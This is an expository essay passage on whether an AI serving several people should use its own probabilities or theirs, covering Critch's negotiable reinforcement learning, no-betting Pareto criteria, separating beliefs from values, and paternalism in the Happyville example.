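Before an AI can act for Ana and Ben, they have to agree to build it. If it will use its own probabilities and neither of them trusts those, they might ask for a different machine, or each get their own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what people in this position would ask for, who could be a couple buying a household robot or two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI. The nations are the more worrying case, because if they can't agree on how a shared system should behave, they may race to build separate ones and have less time to make them safe.

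Critch assumes that people want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that when each person judges by their own beliefs, no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Unlike belief replacement, any such policy uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and over time gives more weight to the people whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

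### The cake bet

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it cuts.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. But they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 90% of 30, or 27, from this bet. Both prefer it, so always splitting isn't Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs.

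A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Once it has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so it faces the same choice either way. With a weight of *r* on Alice and 1 − *r* on Bob, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot splits the cake if *r* is between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person every time. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

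An AI that replaces Alice's and Bob's beliefs with its own, and gives the two people equal weight, therefore splits the cake. Splitting is the better choice whatever probability the AI assigns to red, as long as it uses the same probability for both people.

### How the weights move

Under Critch's rule, the machine picks whichever action gives the highest value of

*w*₁ × *P*₁(observations) × *E*₁(*U*₁) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(observations) × *E*₂(*U*₂)

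Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two people's starting weights, which add up to one. *P*₁(observations) is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has seen. This probability takes the machine's actions as given, so nobody gains weight by correctly predicting them. *E*₁(*U*₁) is the first person's expected utility from the action, according to their beliefs after updating on those observations. This expected utility assumes that the machine will follow the same rule at every later step, so one has to solve the last step first and work backwards, which is why Critch calls the rule a recursion.

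In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. The scores below leave out the weights, since equal weights don't change the ranking. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 18 + 2 = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so Alice gets it all. The robot carries out the bet for any starting weight on Alice between about 18% and 82%.

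The proof has two steps. First, because the machine can randomise between policies, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs. Second, a single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if a hidden coin flip at the start had settled whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. Every observation is evidence about how the coin landed, and the shifting weights are the probabilities of the two sides. Critch notes that this mixes up "is" and "ought", because a red cake counts as evidence that Alice's utility function is the right one to pursue.

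If people share the same beliefs, they predict every observation equally well, the weights never move, and the rule becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum.

When Ana and Ben apply the rule to the flood barrier, the machine doesn't build it at first, because Ana expects building to leave her 5 units worse off and Ben expects it to leave him 2 units worse off. A high reading on the river gauge then raises their probabilities of a flood to about 17% and 73%, as before. Both now want the barrier, so the machine builds it. If the gauge reads high 80% of the time before a flood and 20% of the time otherwise, Ana had given a high reading a 23% chance and Ben had given it 44%. Ben's interests therefore also count for nearly twice as much, relative to Ana's, in the machine's later decisions as they did before the reading.

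Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tested the rule on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five goes astray. In a world where every move worked, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Under the second principal's beliefs, those eight moves had only about a 17% chance of all succeeding, so the first principal's relative weight had grown sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered that impossible, so their weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could raise it again.

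This is harsh on people with poor beliefs. If Alice and Bob made these same predictions about three unrelated cakes and all three were red, Alice's interests would count 729 times as much as Bob's, even in decisions that have nothing to do with cake. Under belief replacement, the machine would disregard Bob's predictions about the colours, but his interests would keep their weight.

People who lose these bets may also want to back out. Desai and colleagues simulated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first world, the second principal expected a good reward until the machine turned, then expected much less. Critch and Russell accept that the arrangement works only if people stick to the contract after losing.

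### Whether the promised gain is real

The table shows what the cake bet is worth at different probabilities of red.

| Probability of red | Bet, Alice | Bet, Bob | Bet, total | Split, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | 27 | 27 | 54 | 40 |
| 90% for both | 27 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% for both | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| 10% for both | 3 | 27 | 30 | 40 |

Together, the two people expect 54 units from the bet, but it always gives them a total of 30, while the best division of the cake would give them 40. The bet falls 10 short of that because the second half of a cake is worth less to a person than the first. If half a cake were worth 15, the total would be 30 whether they bet or split the cake, and the bet would only decide who got the cake.

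Alice and Bob are also each agreeing to a bet that they expect to be very bad for the other. By Alice's beliefs, the bet raises her expected utility from 20 to 27 and cuts Bob's from 20 to 3, while Bob believes the reverse.

Economists have studied deals like this in financial markets. Gilboa and colleagues, who proposed the no-betting test, compare two trades. In one, two people swap an apple for a banana because each prefers the other's fruit. In the other, they bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because one puts the chance at two-thirds and the other at one-third. The same equations describe both trades, so the mathematics can't show whether the gain from a bet is real. The no-betting test distinguishes them because the fruit trade rests on tastes, while the oil bet rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

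The cake bet fails the test because no single belief would make both people want it. Alice prefers the bet to the split only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. The test doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a single belief that would make everyone want a deal exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people, there is some outcome in which their weighted utility is higher with the deal. With equal weights, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 whether the cake is red or green, which is less than the 20 they get from the split.

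People who disagree can still make deals that pass the test. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, but she doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. An investor who puts the chance at only 30% provides the money in return for half the profit. Both would still want this deal if they agreed that the chance was 90%. The test therefore allows Alice and Bob to negotiate many deals that share risk, as long as the gain doesn't depend on their disagreement.

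The bet fails the test, but the split doesn't rank above it either, so the two options are unranked. Under no-betting Pareto dominance, one option ranks above another only if the people involved also prefer it by their own beliefs, and Alice and Bob prefer the bet.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it did, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would replace the pillow for $50. Each man expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

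Their belief-neutral criterion is for a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. An arrangement is inefficient if, under every weighted average of people's beliefs, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Under Alice's beliefs, the cake bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 3/4 and otherwise split it, the arrangement would be worth 27.5 to her and 5 to Bob. Similar lotteries beat the bet under Bob's beliefs and under every average of the two, so the bet is inefficient. Always splitting the cake is efficient under all of these beliefs. The argument doesn't require adding Alice's units to Bob's, so it works even if their units aren't comparable.

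So the bet seems to benefit both Alice and Bob only because they disagree, at least if they care only about cake. (Brunnermeier and colleagues allow that people might bet for fun, which a planner can find out by asking them.) It is less clear that anyone should stop them. The belief-neutral criterion rests on the assumption that someone has reasoned badly. If Alice and Bob are rational and just started from different priors, a planner has no distortion to correct. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that rational people may have different priors, but set that case aside.

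The two criteria also differ in which beliefs they allow. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief, because if some people are wrong, they might all be wrong. This makes their test easy to get around. Alice and Bob could add a clause to the bet that gives each of them a whole cake if the cake is blue. Neither thinks that can happen, but both would want the bet if they both believed the cake was blue, so it passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of an extra state that gives everybody eternal bliss. Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only averages of the beliefs that people actually hold, but their test can then miss a mistake that everyone makes.

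The belief-neutral criterion lets a planner add beliefs to this set or remove some for good reason. If an AI's record were strong enough, a planner could shrink the set to a single probability, the AI's own. The criterion would then become a form of belief replacement.

Without such a record, neither criterion supports building the flood barrier. Ana and Ben's refusal passes the no-betting test, and the belief-neutral criterion is inconclusive about it. The same problem arises in Brunnermeier and colleagues' variant of the pillow story, in which Wilson thinks that the pillow is probably poisonous and that removing it would be worth $100. Cutting the pillow open is then a loss by Stiglitz's beliefs and a gain by Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases. The cake and the duel are easier cases for belief replacement than the barrier, because in each of them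 any shared probability leads to the same answer.

Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. People arguably have a right to bet on their own beliefs, but Gilboa and colleagues would be troubled if a pension fund offered its members half the market's return and explained that it had adopted more optimistic beliefs on their behalf. This example also counts against belief replacement when nobody can check the AI's beliefs, because such an AI is in the same position as the fund.

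The same problem comes up when people choose rules for making later decisions. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Both sides support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, since each expects to get its way. To address this, the paper judges voting rules under a common set of beliefs. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition, which demands one shared probability, may be too narrow when people don't reason with exact probabilities.

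Critch's practical reason for offering the bet still holds, because people decide whether to join a project by what they expect to get from it. Their decision also depends on their alternatives. If Alice and Bob each expect 15 from having their own robots, they will accept a shared one that splits the cake. If each expects 22, they will turn down the split and accept the bet. Critch's theorem doesn't account for these alternatives. It also doesn't set the starting weights, so a machine that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too.

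### When people share evidence or trust the AI

The theorem applies to people who know each other's beliefs, know that the others know theirs, and still don't want to change their minds. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. They add that a disagreement the machine can't mediate is enough.

This is a strong assumption. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite well-known results that rational people who share a prior can't have common knowledge that they disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. When Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure of green, she should wonder what he has seen. If they still disagree after taking each other's beliefs into account, either they have different priors or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

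Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50%. Alice then saw the baker buy red colouring, and Bob saw a green cake box. If the clues are independent and each favours its colour by nine to one, they cancel out, and both people return to 50% once they share what they saw. The bet is now worth only 15 to each of them, so both want the split. As with Mongin's urn, an AI doesn't need to overrule anyone once they have shared their evidence. Critch suggests that people might trade for such evidence, with Alice giving up some of her weight in return for what Bob knows.

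But if Ana and Ben both trust the AI enough to adopt whatever probability it reports, its report is one more observation for the machine to use. Once they have updated on it, each wants the machine to judge floods by the AI's probability. In this case, people who follow Critch's rule choose that part of belief replacement for themselves.

They may still not choose fixed weights. If Ana thinks there is a 5% chance of a flood and would adopt whatever probability the AI reports, the reports she expects must average 5%. Ben's must average 40%. So they disagree about what the AI will report, even though both trust it completely. If the only possible reports are 0% and 50%, Ana gives the higher one a 10% chance and Ben gives it 80%. When the AI reports 50%, Critch's rule multiplies Ben's weight relative to Ana's by eight. This is a bet on the forecast, open to the same objections as the bet on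 the cake. If they hear the report before they bargain, they already share a probability and have nothing to bet on.

The decision can also change when only one person trusts the AI. If Ana accepts the AI's 25% and Ben stays at 40%, she expects to gain 15 units from the barrier and he expects to lose 2. With equal weights, the negotiated machine now builds the barrier, while still using Ben's own probability to calculate his expected loss.

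However, shared evidence doesn't always bring people's beliefs closer together. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies people who don't update their beliefs in the standard way. In one example, two traders each start with 5 units of a good in every possible state of the world, so neither has any risk to hedge. Public news then leaves them with different beliefs, and both prefer a trade that gives one of them 5.30 units in one state and 4.81 in the others. They are betting on a disagreement that the news created.

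People may also misreport their beliefs, Critch warns, to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Ana and Ben's negotiated machine would build the barrier if Ana claimed to believe the chance of a flood was 25%, whatever she really thought. An AI that uses its own probabilities removes this incentive, although Ana could still overstate how much a flood would cost her, or show the AI only the evidence that suits her.

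## Whether a person's beliefs can be separated from their values

Belief replacement keeps Ana's utilities and discards her probability of a flood. We have taken both as given so far, but a real AI would have to infer them, most obviously from her choices. Very different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to exactly the same choices, so her choices are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Two readings of Ana

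Suppose the AI has watched Ana make many decisions about the river, and they all fit the numbers used so far. She puts the chance of a flood at 5%. She would lose 100 units in a flood without the barrier, and 10 units with it whether or not there is a flood.

Her decisions fit a second set of numbers equally well. In this one, she puts the chance of a flood at 50%. Her utilities are −10 for a flood without the barrier, −1 for a flood with it, 0 for a dry year without it, and −19 for a dry year with it.

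Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and those products are the same in both sets. Without the barrier, a flood contributes −5 in either set, as 5% of −100 or as 50% of −10. With the barrier, the flood contributes −0.5 and the dry year −9.5. Ana's expected utility is therefore −5 without the barrier and −10 with it in both sets, so her choices cannot show which set is right.

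*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that a person's choices stay the same if any nonzero probabilities replace the original ones and the utilities in each state of the world are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. For Ana, this divides the flood utilities by 10 and multiplies the dry-year utilities by 1.9. Adding a fixed amount to all her utilities in a flood also leaves her choices unchanged, so her choices don't reveal how bad a flood is for her in itself.

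On the second reading, Ana has state-dependent utility, meaning the same result is worth more or less to her depending on the state of the world. Paying for the barrier lowers her utility by 19 units in a dry year but only 1 in a flood. People can have utilities like this. A flood might ruin the whole village and leave her little to spend money on, while in a dry year the same money would send her daughter to college.

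The table shows what happens when the AI uses its own 25% estimate in three interpretations of Ana. A dry year without the barrier counts as 0 in all three.

| Ana's own chance of a flood | Flood, no barrier | Flood, barrier | Dry year, barrier | No barrier, at the AI's 25% | Barrier, at the AI's 25% | Better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −100 | −10 | −10 | −25 | −10 | Barrier |
| 25% | −20 | −2 | −12.7 | −5 | −10 | No barrier |
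| 50% | −10 | −1 | −19 | −2.5 | −14.5 | No barrier |

The AI's estimate favours the barrier for Ana if her own probability is below about 13.6%, and counts against it if her probability is higher.

In the middle row, Ana already agrees with the AI about the river and refuses the barrier because of what she values, so replacing her belief does not change the decision. A similar explanation fits Ben's choices. Because their choices are consistent with either description, a designer can call their refusal a factual mistake if he wants the barrier, or a matter of taste if he doesn't.

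This is also a problem for the theorems about groups. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that rules like Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto, which covers only choices where people agree on the odds, can't be applied until people's beliefs have been identified. Knowing everyone's state-dependent utilities wouldn't remove the impossibility results. According to *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a coherent compromise that respects two people's shared preferences still exists only under very restrictive conditions.

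Baccelli develops an example that the economist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. A dollar he wins if she lives is worth twice as much to him as a dollar he wins if she dies, so he bets like someone who puts her chances at two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets as if he were certain she would live.

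In both cases Mr. Smith satisfies every condition in Savage's theory, so the theorist could not detect the problem from his bets. Other reactions would show up there. If her death would make him more cautious with money, for example, the outcome he seems to think more likely can change with the size of the stakes. Savage answered Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed the undetectable version in 1990, and Edi Karni has worked on the problem for decades. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler found that many probabilities fit the same preferences when utility depends on events, and they proposed an economic reason for selecting one.

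### Assumptions and questions that restore a single answer

Savage's theory gets a single answer by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. If losing a given sum of money hurts Ana equally in a flood and in a dry year, only the 5% reading fits her choices. Tsakas calls this assumption an arbitrary choice of model, because nothing in Ana's behaviour supports it over the alternatives.

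Savage also suggested describing results more fully, so that "$50 and the operation failed" and "$50 and the operation succeeded" count as different results. But Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires people to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation succeeded" even if the operation fails.

Some economists work only with the products. The figures −5, −0.5 and −9.5 are enough to predict what Ana will do about the river, and for many purposes that is sufficient. But an AI can't replace Ana's probability with its own unless it knows what hers was, because it has to take hers out of those products first.

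Baccelli argues that when people can't influence the event in question, a complete solution has to draw on more than their choices. Baccelli favours a method devised by Karni and Schmeidler, which asks Mr. Smith whether he would prefer hypothetical results such as "$100 and the operation succeeded" or "$0 and the operation failed", and how he would choose between lotteries over such results with stated odds. Because the odds are stated, his answers don't depend on his own beliefs and reveal only his utilities. Dividing the products of probability and utility inferred from his real bets by those utilities then gives his probabilities. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) sets out the conditions for this, including that his hypothetical and real preferences agree within each state. The method still can't recover his exact probability for a state in which nothing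 matters to him.

These questions are strange because Mr. Smith would have to choose between an option in which his wife is certainly alive and one in which she is certainly dead. Nobody can face that choice, so no behaviour can confirm his answer.

An AI acting for Ana could ask her a simpler question, whether she would want the barrier if the chance of a flood were 25%. She would say yes on the first reading and no on the other two. Baccelli mentions a proof that questions about one supposed probability aren't enough to identify what a person actually believes, but belief replacement discards Ana's actual belief and needs only her preferences at the AI's probability. Enough questions of this kind would reveal those preferences, as long as she can imagine believing the chance is 25% and accurately reports what she would then prefer.

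Tsakas's method uses real bets. Suppose a man is paralysed and his wife would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are a misleading guide to how likely she thinks it is. He enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got. The researcher can therefore offer her bets on drug or placebo that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Within each set, money is worth the same to her whichever way she bets.

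Suppose her bets show that she would be 80% sure he had got the drug if he recovered, and 40% sure if he didn't. She also knows that the overall chance he got it is 50%. Those figures are consistent only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovering, because a quarter of 80% plus three-quarters of 40% is 50%. She must therefore give him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a drug.

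This replaces the assumption that she values money equally in both cases with a more believable one, that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake. For Ana, the AI would need an event with known odds that is connected to floods but doesn't matter to her once she knows whether the river flooded. Tsakas argues that one can nearly always construct something suitable.

Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that when people don't maximise expected utility, their choices often identify both their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities. Tsakas notes, though, that in some theories without expected utility maximisation, choices still don't identify both.

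### Inferring values from people who make mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine learning term for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose nearly optimally, apart from random mistakes. If someone keeps acting on a false belief, these methods can wrongly infer that the person wants the results.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, drop that assumption. Their program uses the path someone took through a small town to calculate the probability of many possible combinations of beliefs, utilities and susceptibility to temptation. In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one would have passed a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have set out for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed that day.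 The program assigns a probability to each explanation. An AI helping this person should tell them where else to get noodles if they wanted noodles, but that information is no use to them if they were only avoiding doughnuts.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, get further by starting with tasks where they already know what the person wants. They work out which beliefs about how things move would make the person's actions sensible, then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. They tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. In this very small-scale example of belief replacement, the software worked out where each player was trying to go, given the player's own idea of the physics, and then took the action that would get there under the real physics.

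Even here, a single known task isn't enough to identify the player's beliefs, because the player's actions would also fit the belief that every button leads straight to the flags. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks, or by assuming that people's beliefs aren't too far from the truth. They found that learning the beliefs without knowing the goals is usually too hard in practice.

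More recent systems often make a stronger assumption. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring someone's goals and beliefs together, but then assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly. This simplifies the calculation, but it also means the model can't find any mistaken beliefs to replace.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without assumptions like these the problem has no solution. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's errors. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Ana might want nothing and just happen to act as she does. She might want to perform exactly the actions she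 performs. Or she might want the opposite and always choose the worst action for her goals. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI can predict everything she does.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. All three of these odd descriptions of Ana are about as short as any description of her can be. They conjecture that a realistic description would be longer because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

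They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the length of the description. So an Ana who hates flood damage and plans well takes about as long to describe as an Ana who loves flood damage and always chooses the plan that causes the least of it. An AI that accepted the second description and corrected her planning would try to flood her house.

People work out what other people want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that an AI needs some too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. This would rule out the Ana who plans perfectly badly, but it wouldn't help choose between the three readings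 in the table, because Ana is perfectly rational in all of them.

### Goals that contain beliefs

Suppose the AI has asked Ana enough questions to settle on the first reading. The 100 units she would lose in a flood may also depend on a belief. Perhaps 70 of them come from her belief that nobody can repair a flooded house and that she would have to leave the village. According to the AI's world model, builders could have the house dry again by spring. If the AI corrects only the chance of a flood, to 25%, she would expect to lose 25 units without the barrier. That is more than the 10 units she gives up to have it, so she is better off with it. If the AI also corrects her belief about repairs, her loss in a flood falls to 30 units and her expected loss to 7.5, so she is better off without the barrier.

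Ricky Loynd made a general objection of this kind in a 2007 online comment on coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal requires the AI to tell goals from beliefs, but Loynd argued that most human goals contain beliefs, which rest on further beliefs. Removing them all would eventually leave only biological drives, which animals have too. When someone we love dies, an identical twin with the same drives can't replace them, because we valued that person's mind, including its mistaken beliefs. An AI that substitutes its own beliefs would therefore discard what people value in each other, unless someone can distinguish the beliefs it should replace from those it should keep. Loynd added that simple examples where this distinction is obvious don't show that anyone can make it in general.

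The point about grief seems weaker than the rest. Belief replacement changes the probabilities the AI uses to plan but leaves people's minds unchanged. An AI with accurate beliefs can still count the death of a person with inaccurate ones as a terrible loss. Values can also outlast the beliefs that produced them. Ana may have moved to the village because she thought it was safe for children, and still love it after learning that it isn't.

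But Loynd is right that someone has to draw the line between beliefs and values. One strict rule would treat every prediction as a belief, however deep it lies, and keep only what a person wants for its own sake. This works well enough for house repairs, since Ana wants to stay in the village and would be glad to hear that she could.

Separating beliefs from values works much less well for religion. Suppose a man asks the AI to spend a third of his savings on burial rites for his brother, because he believes that his brother's soul won't find rest without them. The AI's world model gives this almost no probability. If he values the rites only as a means to his brother's rest, the AI doesn't pay for them. If he also values the rites themselves, it does. He may never have asked himself which is true, because he has never doubted that the rites work.

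The argument from accuracy is also weakest for religious beliefs, because nobody can check an AI's record on souls the way we can check its record on floods. An AI that applied its own single view when acting for people of several faiths would have to treat many of their most important aims as mistakes.

Beliefs about oneself raise a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide people's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Belief replacement is easiest with practical goals, because people often keep the same goal and change their methods when circumstances change. Identity includes long-term commitments to act in keeping with who people think they are, which depends partly on their beliefs. Ben might refuse to leave the riverbank because he thinks his family has farmed it for three hundred years. If the AI finds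 a deed showing that his grandfather bought the land in 1951, it could conclude that Ben no longer has a reason to stay. Ben might answer that the land is his home regardless of when his family bought it.

In a later online discussion of Loynd's comment, one participant raised the more extreme case of a man who had built his life around a delusional theory of time. This participant thought the man's values were so tangled up with his false beliefs that there was no single correct way to separate them. Another participant warned against predicting the result of a process that nobody had yet specified.

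### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Many ordinary concepts mix facts with values. Philosophers call these concepts "thick", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give beauty, humour and health as examples. "Preference" is thin by comparison, because it describes how someone ranks things but not why.

Suppose Ben says that the valley is a healthy place to live, and the AI knows that people there die two years younger than average. Whether Ben is wrong depends on what he means by "healthy". If he means that people there live long lives, he has made a factual mistake. If he means that his neighbours are strong, spend their days outdoors and are rarely miserable, the AI's figure doesn't show that he is wrong. An AI that simply assigned its own probability to "the valley is healthy" would replace Ben's idea of health along with his factual beliefs.

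A safer approach is to correct only the facts that go into the judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as how helpful or beautiful each one is, weighs those standards against each other as far as they can, and then chooses. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought that closer. An AI could supply its own estimates of what happened and keep the person's standard for what counts as help. To do this for Ben, it would have to know how he uses the word "healthy", which his choices alone may not reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models could provide a rough version of this knowledge, since they have learned from human text how people use such words.

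The second step can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. The AI then has no utility function to take over, so if it chooses for them, it has to make its own value judgment, however accurate its facts are.

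### Partial separation and direct questions

One reply in the later discussion of Loynd's comment was that the separation doesn't have to be perfect. Everyone's beliefs are separate from their desires to some extent, and for some people the separation is clear enough to show how to help them. Similarly, medieval monks had herbal remedies that worked to some degree, although they had no general theory of medicine. Another reply was that the line between beliefs and desires belongs in the procedure for correcting people rather than in the people themselves. This may well be true, but whoever writes the procedure then decides where the line goes.

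Partial separation is enough for many everyday cases. An AI can replace Ana's estimate of a flood and still pay for the burial rites. It could let people decide which of their beliefs it replaces by replacing a belief only when they say they would choose differently if it were false. Ana would probably say this about the flood, but Ben might not say it about his family's three hundred years on the river.

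This requires asking people, which is also the simplest way to choose between the readings of Ana. Economists have mostly preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly because, as Baccelli explains, this is meant to ensure that people will act on those beliefs. But some research already combines stated beliefs with real choices, which is the kind of data belief replacement would need. Tsakas describes 2008 work in which Adeline Delavande used women's own estimates of their chance of pregnancy, and the birth control methods they chose, to work out how they valued the possible outcomes.

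People's answers also depend on how one asks. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. People's preferences also change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and on the order of survey questions. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want partly creates the answer.

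How much this matters depends on how precise the answer has to be. If Ana says that the chance of a flood is about one in twenty, her real estimate would have to be nearly three times as high before the barrier stopped being the better choice for her at the AI's figure of 25%. The wording of a question probably wouldn't shift the estimate that much for someone who has lived by the river for years. But to find out whether the man who wants the burial rites values them for their own sake, the AI has to ask him to imagine that his brother has no soul. He may refuse, or the question may change what he believes.

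## Paternalism and consent

Even if the AI knows Ana's utilities exactly and has an excellent record of predicting floods, it still needs some justification for acting on its own estimate after she has said no. Since Portney (1992) described an imaginary town in *Trouble in Happyville*, economists have used it to argue about cases like this.

### A town that doesn't believe the experts

Happyville's drinking water contains a natural substance that all thousand adult residents think may be causing the town's high cancer rate. Each of them would pay $1,000 a year for a treatment system that removes it. The director of environmental protection has asked the world's ten best risk assessors to test the substance, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. None of them finds that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses, and all would stake their reputations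 on its being harmless. The director has explained this clearly to the residents many times, but they distrust all government officials, so they are still frightened and still want to pay.

Portney asks whether the yearly benefits of removing the substance are a million dollars, zero or something in between, and he doesn't say which answer he prefers.

Cost-benefit analysis normally measures a benefit by what people would pay for it, which in Happyville gives a million dollars. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* defends this approach, arguing that we can learn people's preferences only from what they freely choose, so any judgment about the public interest has to start from those choices. Hédoin's *Normative Economics and Paternalism* (2015) distinguishes three reasons for respecting people's preferences: people may know best what is good for them, satisfying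 their preferences may usually serve their interests in practice, or it may be right to let them decide by their own idea of their good. Evidence that people choose badly weakens the first two reasons but not the third. Because Happyville's residents are wrong about the water, the million-dollar figure has to be justified by their right to decide.

The argument for valuing the treatment at zero is that the residents want to pay for fewer cancers, and the treatment won't prevent any. Belief replacement seems to give the same answer, since it combines the residents' dislike of cancer with the experts' estimate of its probability.

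But fear is bad for people even when the danger isn't real. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, argues that well-being depends on both objective and perceived risk, partly because of the fear that comes with perceived risk. If relief from fear is worth $150 a year to each resident, the benefits are $150,000. An AI can reach this figure using only its own probabilities if it counts fear as an outcome. It would first have to find out how much of each resident's $1,000 is for health and how much is for peace of mind, which the residents have probably never asked themselves. A closely related paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, openly assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means paternalism.

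If the residents' fear counts and the treatment plant's only benefit is reassurance, a fake plant would provide the same benefit for less money. Anyone who thinks the director shouldn't build one must think the residents are owed honesty as well as welfare.

### Why a paternalist might clean the water anyway

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare two benevolent directors. The populist maximises residents' welfare according to the residents' own pessimistic beliefs about their water, and so invests in cleaning it. The paternalist uses the director's beliefs instead, but may still invest, because the director has to account for how people respond to regulation.

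Suppose fear of the tap water makes each resident spend $400 a year on bottled water, and a treatment plant would cost each of them $300 a year. If they go back to drinking tap water once the plant is built, each saves $100 a year, even though the plant does nothing for their health. So the director can have a good reason to build it even while completely sure that the water is already safe.

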